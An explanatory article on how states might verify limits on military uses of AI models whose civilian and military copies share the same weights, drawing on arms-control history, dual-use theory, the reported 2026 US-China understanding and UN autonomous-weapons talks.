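# Verifying limits on military AI when civilian and military users run the same model

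## One model in civilian and military roles

Verifying limits on military AI means checking whether a state keeps a promise about what its armed forces do with artificial intelligence. Armed forces increasingly use the same general-purpose models as companies and private citizens. A model that writes a firm's software can also summarise intelligence or help plan a strike. Specialists call a technology with both civilian and military applications dual use. Chemicals and machine tools have been dual-use goods for decades, and states have some practice in policing them. With AI, civilian and military users can run exact copies of the same file.

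### From one training run to three deployments

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The program splits a text into fragments, turns the fragments into numbers, and uses the weights, layer by layer, to calculate a probability for every fragment that might come next. It then picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

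Training sets the weights. The developer starts with random numbers, has the program predict the next fragment in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answers more probable. For a leading model, this takes many thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on a much smaller body of data, such as polite answers or military staff papers, and produces a new file that differs somewhat from the old one. Inference means running the model to get answers, and it leaves the weights unchanged whether the model is writing wedding speeches or strike plans.

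A model's answer *y* depends on its weights *w* and its input *x*, so *y* = *f*(*w*, *x*). (Models choose partly at random among likely fragments, so the same *x* can give different answers, but this doesn't affect the argument below.) The input includes the user's question, standing instructions, documents that other software has fetched, and readings from any connected tool. If *w* is the same everywhere, the difference between civilian and military use lies in *x* and in what people and machines do with *y*.

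The route of OpenAI's o3 from commercial product to nuclear weapons laboratory is partly public. OpenAI released the model in April 2025 to users of ChatGPT, and businesses could rent it through Microsoft's cloud. According to Keating (2026), in a passage from *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* that van der Weij quotes on the forum LessWrong, an OpenAI representative travelled with armed guards the following month to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases. By August, o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, for research that includes how plutonium ages (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The laboratory called it "OpenAI's latest o3 reasoning model" and mentioned no special version. OpenAI had earlier promised the laboratory "o1 or another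 o-series model", which suggests that the choice of model was fairly flexible.

Around the file, nearly everything changes. Arrangements differ from contract to contract, but a typical pattern looks like this:

| | Public service | Company's private cloud | Classified military network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | one file | the same file | the same file, or a fine-tuned descendant |
| Standing instructions | the developer's | the company's, on top of the developer's | those of the ministry or its contractor |
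| Filters (programs that screen requests and answers) | the developer's | the developer's, with some room to negotiate | whatever the contract provides |
| Connected tools and data | web search, uploaded files | code, e-mail, customer records | sensor feeds, diplomatic cables, intelligence databases |
| Users | anyone with an account | employees | cleared personnel |
| Logs | with the developer | with the company or its cloud provider | with the state, behind its own security |

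The software around a model strongly affects what it can do. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official attributed the gap to the military set-up, where other software could not call the model directly, the model had no connection to the inbox, and users could not build agents (set-ups in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself). Some of the gap may come from comparing different models. The official's access may also not have been typical, since *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon count of 100,000 agents on the same platform.

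The civilian and military weights may not always match. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) calls the Pentagon's new models "government-tuned", which could mean that they were fine-tuned, which would change the weights, or only that they have different instructions and features. The article also quotes the Pentagon, which describes its edition of ChatGPT as offering "a familiar commercial experience" adapted to military needs. That sounds more like a change to instructions and features, but it doesn't settle the question. Inspectors should plan for the possibility that the weights are identical. Even a fine-tuned copy is inexpensive to make, and any state that holds the civilian weights can make one.

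### What armed forces do with general-purpose models

Engineers used to build each military AI system for a single job. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, by a Harvard study group, describes two examples. The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which the United States developed in the late 1980s, planned the movement of people and supplies. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, at first used image-recognition networks to find and classify possible targets in surveillance data. Anyone who found either program on a government computer could have worked out roughly what it was for. *Code, Command, and Conflict* contrasts such systems with foundation models, which learn general patterns from broad data and which users then adapt to their own needs.

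Office work is the military use of these newer models that involves the most people. Harper reports that 1.7 million of the US Defense Department's three million personnel had used GenAI.mil, the department's portal to commercial models, by September 2026, and that about half a million used it nearly every day. The portal handles sensitive but unclassified material. Much of its use, such as filling in travel forms or drafting policy papers, would look the same in a civilian office.

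Wartime planning and logistics are further along the scale. When the United States went to war with Iran in February 2026, its Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, seated data scientists beside its operations staff. *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the data scientists built about 33 applications in two weeks. One searched incoming State Department cables for anything that might affect bases or overflight rights. Another took about 15 seconds to summarise the previous day's movements for the commander, a job that had previously occupied four or five people for hours. The applications used civilian skills, such as summarising cables and tracking late deliveries, and were military because of their data and their customer.

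The same war drew public attention to targeting support. In its first 24 hours, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform that grew out of Project Maven. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the sequence. Computer-vision models mark a possible target in a satellite or drone feed. A user selects it, and the software compares the available aircraft or weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then orders the strike and watches the result in the same interface. Alongside this sequence, analysts use a language model, at that time Anthropic's Claude, to ask questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections, and get help with possible courses of action. The News, relaying the Washington Post, cites three people familiar with the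 system as saying that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, helped to prioritise targets in real time.

Claude probably accounted for less of the targeting speed than the headlines implied. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) rejects the idea that Claude was the principal driver of target acquisition and regards Maven as the more important system. The dates support this. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match, with roughly 20 people, a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the invasion of Iraq. Palantir announced Claude's arrival on classified networks only in November 2024, so image recognition and well-organised data had already made targeting much more efficient. However, CSIS cites one anonymous official's estimate that language models brought a further fivefold gain in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from computer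 vision.

Other officials are more skeptical of what the models can do. Paul Damchik, a senior adviser in Army intelligence, said in November 2026 that automated target recognition had proved useful but that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today" (Mitchell 2026, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military missions today*). This is consistent with the Transportation Command's experience if we distinguish summarizing documents from judging what an adversary intends. General-purpose models routinely summarize documents, and Damchik's criticism is about judging intent.

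Later in 2026, Maven spread into ordinary administration. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), an article on the Pentagon's chief AI officer, lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among Maven's functions, and more than 100,000 personnel were using the system (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). By September, after a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had also moved all the Maven work from Claude to other suppliers' models, and Maven's users were trying ChatGPT and Grok. The same weights can therefore serve many roles, and the military can use several models for one role within a year.

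More such deployments are planned. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department), lists eight companies that will put their AI on secret and more highly classified networks for "warfighting, intelligence, and enterprise operations". These categories cover almost everything a military does, and Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) notes that the actual uses remain unclear. Military users also don't always need a supplier's cooperation. The Belfer Center's group mentions researchers at Xi'an Technological University who generated military simulations with a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights for anyone to download.

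### What verification means

In arms control, verification is the process by which one party to an agreement gains confidence that another is keeping it, "typically by detecting violations" (Scher and Thiergart, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). The inspecting party checks the inspected party, which computer scientists call the verifier and the prover, respectively. In a treaty between equals, each state usually fills both roles.

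The process starts with a declaration, the inspected party's own statement of what it has and does. Under the New START treaty of 2010, for example, the United States and Russia exchanged data on their long-range nuclear forces twice a year. A declaration is useful even from a state that may lie, because it replaces a vague suspicion with a definite claim that a single undeclared missile can refute. The other side then checks the declaration. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and both also had satellites. Before anyone responds to a mismatch, somebody has to judge whether it is a violation, a clerical error or a disagreement about what the text means.

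Verification ends with a judgement about whether a state has complied. Protests, sanctions and withdrawal are enforcement, which Scher and Thiergart set aside. The 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles shows the difference. In 2014 the United States publicly concluded that Russia had breached the treaty, which Russia denied. Five years later the missiles were still there and the United States withdrew. It had been confident in its judgement throughout but could not make Russia comply. Verification and enforcement are connected, since a state that expects no response has little reason to fear detection, but a good inspection method does not make states willing to act on the findings.

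An agreement between rival states, such as the November 2026 understanding between the United States and China, also differs from a contract in which a supplier sets conditions on a ministry's use of its model. The supplier and the ministry are normally under one legal system, so a court can hear their dispute, and the supplier at least knows which model it delivered. Rival states have no such court, and the inspecting party may never have seen the other side's models or machines. Scher and Thiergart therefore assume that any state that tries to cheat will have ample money and skill. They are hopeful that verification is feasible given enough political will, but judge that the vast majority of the methods they survey need years of research first. The goals they work through in most detail are locating chips, ruling out large secret training runs, and confirming that a test examined the right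 model. Verifying the purpose for which somebody runs a finished model is a further problem.

When the inspected party's civilian and military users run the same weights, an inspecting party could use three technical methods that researchers have proposed. Compute accounting checks whether the work a party has declared explains all the computing power it owns. Deployment attestation provides technical proof of which model and software run on a given machine. Usage monitoring examines requests, answers and records to learn what people are using a deployed model for.

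## Why inspecting the model does not reveal its use

None of these three methods involves examining the weights, because an inspector who understood every number in a general-purpose model would know what it can do but not what its owner does with it. Some older technologies pose milder forms of this problem, and political scientists have a theory about which ones do.

### Distinguishability and integration

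In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe use two variables, distinguishability and integration, to explain why states have limited battleships and long-range missiles but not cyber weapons. Dual use alone can't explain the difference, because nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on physical appearance, how much military and civilian development overlap, how the technology is deployed, and how long it takes to convert from one use to the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks and that would take a long time to add. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can look exactly like one that enriches it for bombs. The harder the two uses are to tell apart, the more inspectors have to see to detect a violation.

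Integration is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. It is high when the technology has many uses and each extra unit is cheap. Inspecting a highly integrated technology can reveal more than the inspectors came to check. Inspectors in a shipyard may learn about the whole navy, while those in an isolated uranium plant learn about uranium. States therefore resist inspections of highly integrated technologies even when they are complying with the agreement.

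Vaynman and Volpe tested these ideas on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or as platforms for weapons. Five of the technologies changed character over time, which gives 29 episodes:

| Distinguishability | Integration | Expected obstacle | Episodes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Few obstacles | 2 | Agreements on both (long-range rockets after 1970, space weapons before 1970) |
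| Low | Low | Detecting violations | 6 | Intrusive inspections for nuclear and chemical technology, a narrow agreement on early biological weapons, nothing for the other three |
| High | High | Disclosing secrets | 16 | Agreements on all, which states mostly checked with their own intelligence or with restricted inspections |
| Low | High | Both | 5 | One agreement, on biological weapons, with no verification system |

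They call the last combination the "dead zone". By their count, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time, as they did with rockets. American and Soviet talks on a missile freeze failed in the 1960s, in large part because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military one. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos, while space launchers had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. With space technology, the two uses became harder to tell apart. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also dock to sabotage it, and three rounds of talks on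 anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

The score of 23 out of 29 probably overstates how well the theory fits the cases. Vaynman and Volpe coded both the causes and the outcomes themselves. The dead zone contains only five episodes, and one of them is motor vehicles, for which their summary lists no negotiations. A bigger problem is that they give modern biotechnology and chemicals the same scores, with military uses hard to distinguish from civilian ones, niche in the armed forces and ubiquitous in the economy, yet place biotechnology in the dead zone and chemicals outside it. Chemical weapons have an intrusive inspection system and biological weapons have none, so something besides the theory's two variables seems to have made the difference.

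Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. They reason by analogy, because their dataset leaves out technologies that only support or improve weapons. However, they give sample scores for a few of these in an online appendix, where they rate both semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated.

General-purpose models score at least as badly. The civilian and military copies can be the same file, from the same training run. A user can convert a civilian copy to military use in the time it takes to type new instructions and attach new documents. Deployments are easier to tell apart, since a classified network with sensor feeds differs from a public chatbot, but the servers look the same from outside the facility. The models are also widely integrated. The Pentagon already uses them for tasks ranging from travel forms to targeting,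 civilian uses are even broader, and another copy of the weights costs almost nothing.

Hickey (2024), writing at OpenAI, refines this placement in *The GPT Dilemma* by rating distinguishability separately at each stage of a model's life: very low for algorithms, low for training data, low to medium for computing power, medium for the software around the model, and high for military hardware. Distinguishability therefore tends to improve as the model gets closer to a weapon. Hickey also proposes a rough measure of how closely the two sectors are connected, which divides the percentage gain in military capability by the percentage gain in civilian capability that produced it. A ratio close to 1 means that the two are nearly impossible to separate. In July 2024 Hickey thought the ratio was low, because models were too unreliable for most military work. Nobody has measured it, but the Pentagon's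 use of commercial models in the Iran war suggests that it has risen considerably.

### How inspectors told an SS-20 from an SS-25

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. This included the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which could fly 10,500 kilometres. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, call the two missiles "externally identical", which overstates the resemblance. The SS-20 had two stages and the SS-25 had three, and their second stages were 2.87 and 3.07 metres long. But their first stages, canisters and railcars were similar, according to a more detailed history, the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*. The Americans worried that an SS-25 canister might contain an SS-20.

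The Soviet Union had assembled the SS-20 at a plant in Votkinsk, near the Urals, and was still assembling the SS-25 there. Up to 30 American inspectors could live beside the plant, patrol its perimeter and watch its gates, but could not enter it. They weighed and measured any departing railcar large enough for a banned missile, and used an imaging system to find the length and diameter of the missile inside. They could have a canister opened eight times a year.

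At missile bases the inspectors relied on another difference, the number of nuclear warheads. An SS-20 carried three and an SS-25 carried one, and three warheads emit neutrons in a different pattern from one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989, an American team took benchmark readings at one base for each missile, and their Soviet escorts confirmed the data. At later inspections the team took readings from the outside of each canister while the escorts watched, and both sides recorded the results. A canister passed if its reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark. Otherwise the Soviets had to open it.

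The team could also pick one canister at random and look inside, whatever the readings. This made up for a weakness in the neutron test, since an SS-20 with two of its warheads removed might have passed for an SS-25.

The method worked because the legal category matched a physical fact that both sides could measure with the same result. Fujimoto and Benz generalise from this case, arguing that arms control has relied on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. They argue that AI has no equivalent that would reveal harmful behaviour in advance. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to break a neural network down into parts that people can understand, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

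That limitation comes from immature science, and better science might remove it. But even mature interpretability could not tell a civilian copy from a military one if their weights are identical, because there is no difference to find. The closer missile analogy is the January 1994 agreement in which the United States and Russia promised to stop aiming their strategic missiles at each other. Neither side could check the promise, because a missile is the same object whichever target its computer holds, and a crew can enter a new target within minutes.

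### The argument from identical weights

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Two copies of a model with identical weights behave identically, given the same input and the same settings. (The settings include the degree of randomness. Different chips can cause small rounding differences, but these don't depend on whether the user is a soldier.)
2. A limit on use concerns what people do with the model, meaning the requests and data they put in and the actions they take on the answers.
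3. Examining the weights can reveal, at the very most, how the model would respond to every possible input.
4. Those responses are the same whether the owner is keeping the limit or breaking it.
5. So examining the weights shows capability and not use.

Probability makes the conclusion sharper. Let *H* be the hypothesis that a state is breaking the limit with a given model, and *T* the result of any test of that model's weights. By Bayes' theorem,

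P(*H* | *T*) / P(not *H* | *T*) = [P(*T* | *H*) / P(*T* | not *H*)] × [P(*H*) / P(not *H*)].

If the weights are the same whether or not there is a violation, *T* is equally probable in both cases, and the fraction in the first bracket on the right is 1. An inspector who thought there was a 20 per cent chance of a violation before the inspection will think the same afterwards. The fraction was far from 1 for the neutron detector, because a three-warhead reading was much more probable if the canister held an SS-20.

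Inspectors faced a similar problem with machine tools after the First World War. The Treaty of Versailles restricted German arms production, and Allied inspectors had to distinguish general machinery from machinery for war in some 7,000 factories, though many machines could do both kinds of work. According to the historian Richard Shuster, whom Vaynman and Volpe cite in their appendix, one firm made artillery under the guise of railway development. Much of the equipment stayed in place, so the inspectors made repeated surprise visits to see what the factories were making.

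A capability test can rule out some military uses of a weak or narrow model, because nobody can use a model for a task it can't do. The test will rarely rule out military use of a leading model, because companies pay for skills that also have military uses, such as planning and document analysis. The argument in this section covers only the weights. Logs, connected tools and the people in the building are separate evidence, and some of it may be very good. When civilian and military users run copies of the same general-purpose model, the weights contain no signs of military use, so Vaynman and Volpe are too optimistic when they write that such signs would lie buried in a system's "opaque source code".

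### Fine-tuned military variants

Armed forces often adapt the models they use, and an adapted model has different weights. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) report that commercial laboratories are working with armed forces to fine-tune models on military data. They also argue that such models can't solve tasks outside their training data, which would make adaptation almost essential. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) list two adapted models among military systems: Defense Llama, from the American company Scale AI, and the Chinese army's ChatBIT. Both are based on Meta's Llama models.

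An inspector could learn something from such a file, and might learn even more from the data used to make it. Hickey points out that fine-tuning data reveal more about an actor than the general data used in the original training. For example, a set of satellite images with every missile launcher labelled has few civilian uses.

Inspectors who find a military variant of a model have evidence of military interest, but they can conclude very little if they don't find one. Users can attach staff manuals to the input of an unmodified model, and Los Alamos appears to have installed the ordinary o3. If the unmodified model performs worse, a state that wants to cheat may accept the loss, or it could fine-tune the model after the inspectors leave. Even a variant that handles military vocabulary may have a permitted use, since the same file could track late ammunition deliveries in one office and rank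 targets in another.

### Separate military models

States could instead create a difference between military and civilian models by agreeing that their armed forces will run only separate military ones. Khlaaf and colleagues have already proposed insulating military systems from commercial models, largely for security rather than verification. Anyone can query a commercial model, and attackers can sometimes extract its training data, or even its weights, from the answers. Personal data in commercial models could also help an adversary find and target people.

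Simmons-Edler and colleagues are more concerned with civilian science. They ask companies and universities to commit publicly to keeping civilian personnel, models, infrastructure and funding separate from military ones, so that military secrecy does not spread through civilian research. They also warn that shared infrastructure could become a lawful target in war, because the first protocol to the Geneva Conventions removes protection from civilian objects that contribute effectively to military action.

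If military and civilian users ran separate models, inspectors could check which model a machine was running instead of having to determine what it was used for. Each state would declare its military model and hand over a fingerprint, a short number that a standard program computes from the model file and that changes if even one weight changes. Any other general-purpose model on a declared military machine would then be a violation, whatever its users were doing with it. Inspectors could also test the military model for abilities that the agreement forbids, without asking civilian users to give them up. Military rockets became distinguishable from civilian ones around 1970 for engineering reasons largely unrelated to treaties, so it isn't absurd to hope that security concerns might similarly lead to separate military AI models.

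A separate military model would be expensive. A ministry would have to train a new model from scratch for each generation or fall behind, and it would lose most of the benefit of civilian investment. Hickey contrasts today's AI companies, which earn most of their revenue from civilian customers, with the early chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, which at one point received up to 95 per cent of its revenue from the military or NASA. A ministry could save money by fine-tuning a civilian model and declaring the result, but the military file would then have a new fingerprint while keeping nearly all the civilian model's abilities.

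Negotiators would also have to decide whether the limits cover office work. Under a strict rule, a Pentagon clerk who used ChatGPT to fill in a travel form would violate the treaty. Exempting unclassified networks would solve that problem, but a state could then hide prohibited work on them. The United States is currently putting commercial models on its classified networks, where such an exemption would not apply.

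### The copied civilian model

Even with perfect separation on declared machines, the civilian weights would still exist and could be copied elsewhere. Hickey observes that weights are relatively small files that people can move without being easily detected. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer it in under 15 minutes.

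Most inspections of physical goods rely on inventory checks, which also can't detect the copying of a model. If a state moves a missile from a declared base to a secret one, or diverts plutonium from a plant, an inventory shows that something is missing. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so the inventory still balances. Inspectors would have to find the copy itself on an undeclared machine.

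Some military users wouldn't need to make a hidden copy of the model, because an officer can open an account with a civilian service and anyone can download openly published weights. A hidden copy also still needs hardware to run on, and serving thousands of military users takes many specialised chips, which are much harder to conceal than a file.

### Limits on capabilities, weapons and behaviour

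Hickey makes four proposals for improving distinguishability, using the INF Treaty as a model. States could agree on red lines, such as a ban on models that can replicate themselves. They could share more information, eventually through a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies". The original Open Skies Treaty let its members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. In the digital version, states would examine one another's models with structured tests and with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. States could also use AI to extract more information from satellites and other intelligence sources, and they could restrict the weapons that models may control.

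The digital treaty would suit red lines that forbid a capability itself. It would do little to verify a limit on use, because a model gets the same test results in a bank as in a command post. Hickey recognises a related difficulty, that inspectors would struggle to confirm which model a weapon runs because software is so easy to change. States may also keep the most important test results secret. For example, a government has good reason not to disclose that its model can spot the movements of a rival's mobile nuclear launchers.

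Hickey considers better intelligence the most promising of the four proposals but concedes that there is too little research on it. AI could compare images, infrared data and radio signals, so a deceptive state would have to falsify them all consistently. This should help with monitoring military activity that is visible from orbit, but it is unlikely to reveal which requests staff officers are typing into a language model.

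Restrictions on weapons seem more robust, because a weapon keeps its physical limits regardless of its software. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defence system that could stop short- and medium-range missiles but not longer-range ones. The United States could deploy it to show that it was defending against Iran and not against Russia. A better model might predict the path of a long-range missile, but the interceptors would still need new hardware to reach the missile.

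For everything in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states manage behaviour instead of limiting what others may possess, and look for the effects of actions. Inspectors would then need much less access to secret systems. But Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a state could respond only after the damage is done. That may be acceptable for a border incident but hardly for a nuclear launch.

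## What a limit on military AI can cover

An agreement on military AI could forbid models from having a certain ability, cap the computing power that armed forces use, keep models off certain machines, rule out certain tasks, or require a person to decide before anyone acts on a model's answer. Inspectors would have to verify something different for each kind of limit. When civilian and military users run the same weights, some of these checks no longer work, others are unaffected, and a few become easier.

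### Five kinds of limit

| Limit on | Example | Fact an inspector needs | Who holds it | Do identical models defeat the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability or training data | No model may be able to copy itself to other computers; no training on labelled images of missile launchers | What the model can do, or which data went into it | The developer | No, if the ban covers civilian models too. Yes, if it covers only the armed forces |
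| Military computing | At most 2,000 AI chips for the armed forces | How many chips exist, and whose work each one does | Data-centre operators; chip makers and cloud companies have partial records | Not for counting the chips. Largely, for deciding which of them do military work |
| Location | No general-purpose model inside a weapon | Which software a machine runs, and what the machine can connect to | The armed force that operates it, and the manufacturer | No |
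| Tasks | No ranking of targets | What users ask the model and what they do with the answers | Military users, and whoever keeps their logs | Yes, if inspectors see only the model. They need records of its use |
| Human decision | No attack without a person's approval | Whether someone with authority considered the attack and approved it beforehand | The commander, the staff and the command system's records | They make no difference, because the fact is not in the model |

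A ban on an ability is easiest to check when it applies to everybody. If no model may be able to copy itself, inspectors can test one copy, take its fingerprint, and apply the result to every machine that holds the same file. However, testers who fail to draw out an ability haven't proved that it is missing, and fine-tuning can restore one that the developer removed. A ban that binds only the armed forces means very little if civilians keep a model with the ability, since a ministry can copy the civilian file.

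A further difficulty with limits on training data is that training is over by the time anyone inspects the model. The weights contain no list of the texts and images the model was trained on, so inspectors would depend heavily on the developer's records.

Inspectors can count chips, but assigning each one to the armed forces or to civilians is much harder. A chip in a commercial data centre can help answer a student's question and then a staff officer's a second later, with no change to the model weights in its memory. A cap on all of a state's AI chips would avoid this problem, but it would restrict civilian users across the economy as well as the armed forces.

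A location limit depends on what software is on a machine, and inspectors can identify a known model exactly by its fingerprint. The limit is easier to enforce for the largest models, since a terabyte of weights is more than a single AI chip's memory can hold and far more than a small missile could carry. But models with a few billion weights run on a laptop, and a drone with a radio can use a model running elsewhere. A useful location limit would therefore have to cover connections as well as files, and inspectors would have to consider software that the owner loads after they leave.

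OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon includes limits on tasks, and the Chemical Weapons Convention similarly bans chemicals by purpose. To check a limit on AI tasks, inspectors would want to see the requests sent to the model and its answers, which may be among the most sensitive records a ministry has. Even complete records could leave inspectors unsure what the model was used for, because an officer who asks for a list of a region's bridges by load capacity may be routing an aid convoy or choosing bombing targets.

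A rule about human decisions concerns what happened in a command post, so it would be just as hard to check if the armed forces ran a separate model of their own. It also covers a range of practices, since a person may approve every target, approve a plan with hundreds of targets in it, or watch a countdown with the power to stop it. On the first day of the Iran war, American strikes averaged about one every 86 seconds. Ten officers sharing the approvals around the clock would have had about 14 minutes for each, though officers had presumably approved many of the targets long before the war. The inspected party writes the log of these approvals. Even an accurate log can't show whether an officer who took 14 minutes was thinking about the target, though it can show that somebody pressed a button after two seconds, which looks like a formality.

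### Counting and capping

Nuclear arms control has mostly limited the number of weapons. New START capped each side at 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, argues that states cannot count and cap AI like missiles because it is a general capability.

A second missile costs roughly as much as the first, and it will do about the same damage next year as this year. But a model is one file whether ten people use it or ten million, so a cap on the number of models would not restrain anyone. Chips can be counted and capped, but better software gets more work out of the same chip. If software improvements doubled the work per chip every year, after four years a cap of 2,000 chips would permit as much work as 32,000 chips did at the start.

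Counting missiles was less simple than this objection suggests. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers, mainly silos and submarine tubes, but did not count missiles or warheads. Satellites could photograph a silo but not a missile in a warehouse. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. In both cases, negotiators counted something visible as a rough proxy for what worried them. Chips could also serve as a proxy, though a worse one than silos if software keeps improving quickly.

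Lamberth and Scharre (2023) argue in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that states can limit specific military uses of AI without limiting AI as a whole. Lasers are a helpful precedent. A 1995 protocol bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, without requiring anyone to count lasers or cap their power. Armies still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs.

This defeats the objection as far as writing an agreement goes, but Lamberth and Scharre themselves treat verifying one as a serious obstacle. Doctors can examine the eyes of a blinding weapon's victims, so a state could hardly use such a weapon on a large scale in secret. But a missile's crater doesn't show whether a model launched the missile by itself or an officer approved the launch.

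### The Shenzhen understanding

The limit that the United States and China reportedly agreed on in November 2026 concerns human involvement in military decisions. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, and US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the outcome on CNBC the next day. According to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) He added that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he worded it differently, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without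 a human being involved".

These are three different rules. Suppose a general sends a swarm of drones into a border region, where a model picks the vehicles to hit. The first version covers "any" military decision, so it would seem to require a person to be involved in the decision to hit each vehicle, and perhaps also when a model reroutes a truckload of ammunition. The second depends on whether hitting one vehicle is a "major" action. The third is satisfied because a human was involved when the operation began. "Involved" is also vague, since it could describe the officer who authorises a strike or the one who typed the question. A television interview shouldn't be held to the standard of a treaty, but anyone who turned the understanding into a treaty would have to choose among these meanings.

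Beijing's account of the meeting is more general. Xinhua, the state news agency, published *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) the day before Bessent spoke. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The report does not mention military decisions. It also presents the remark as Xi's view of what the countries should do, and uses the word "agreed" only for a plan about the wider relationship.

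Xi's formula was not new either. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that the Chinese government had already affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control" after Xi's visit to Washington in September. So what Bessent called a major achievement of the November trip looks, in the Chinese version, much like a repetition. Bessent could still be right, because governments choose what to publish and Xi may have agreed to more than Xinhua reported. But an American official who accused China of breaking the understanding would be relying on Bessent's words for the military part of it.

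Neither Bessent nor Xinhua mentioned any way to check compliance. Reuters referred to human involvement "and other safeguards" without naming the other safeguards. Eight days after the interview, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

The understanding follows two earlier steps. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". That promise is much easier to interpret because launching a nuclear weapon is a rare and well-defined act, but it also came with no inspections. At the September 2026 summit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)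 reports that they also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

Lonergan classes the September steps as confidence-building measures rather than arms control, because they have no enforcement or verification. Such measures are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and lower the risk of accidental escalation. Lonergan was writing two weeks before Shenzhen, but the description also fits the November understanding. Like the 1994 promise to stop aiming missiles, that understanding may influence what officers are willing to do even though the other side can't check it. The incident channel might help more with verification. After an unexplained strike, one government could ask the other whether a person had ordered it, and intercepted messages or a defector might later contradict a definite answer.

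### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The broader negotiations concern autonomous weapons, which the UN defines as weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. The negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members, to which states add protocols on particular weapons, such as the ban on blinding lasers. The members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. They adopted their most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions and other remnants of war, in 2003.

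Under its mandate, a group of government experts worked from 2024 to 2026 on elements of an instrument, "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025), so the result might or might not be legally binding. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

Supporters of a treaty then tried to move from discussion to negotiation. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. A group of seven countries wanted the draft a year earlier. On 29 October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee voted for a resolution that called for progress towards negotiations. Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North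 Korea voted against.

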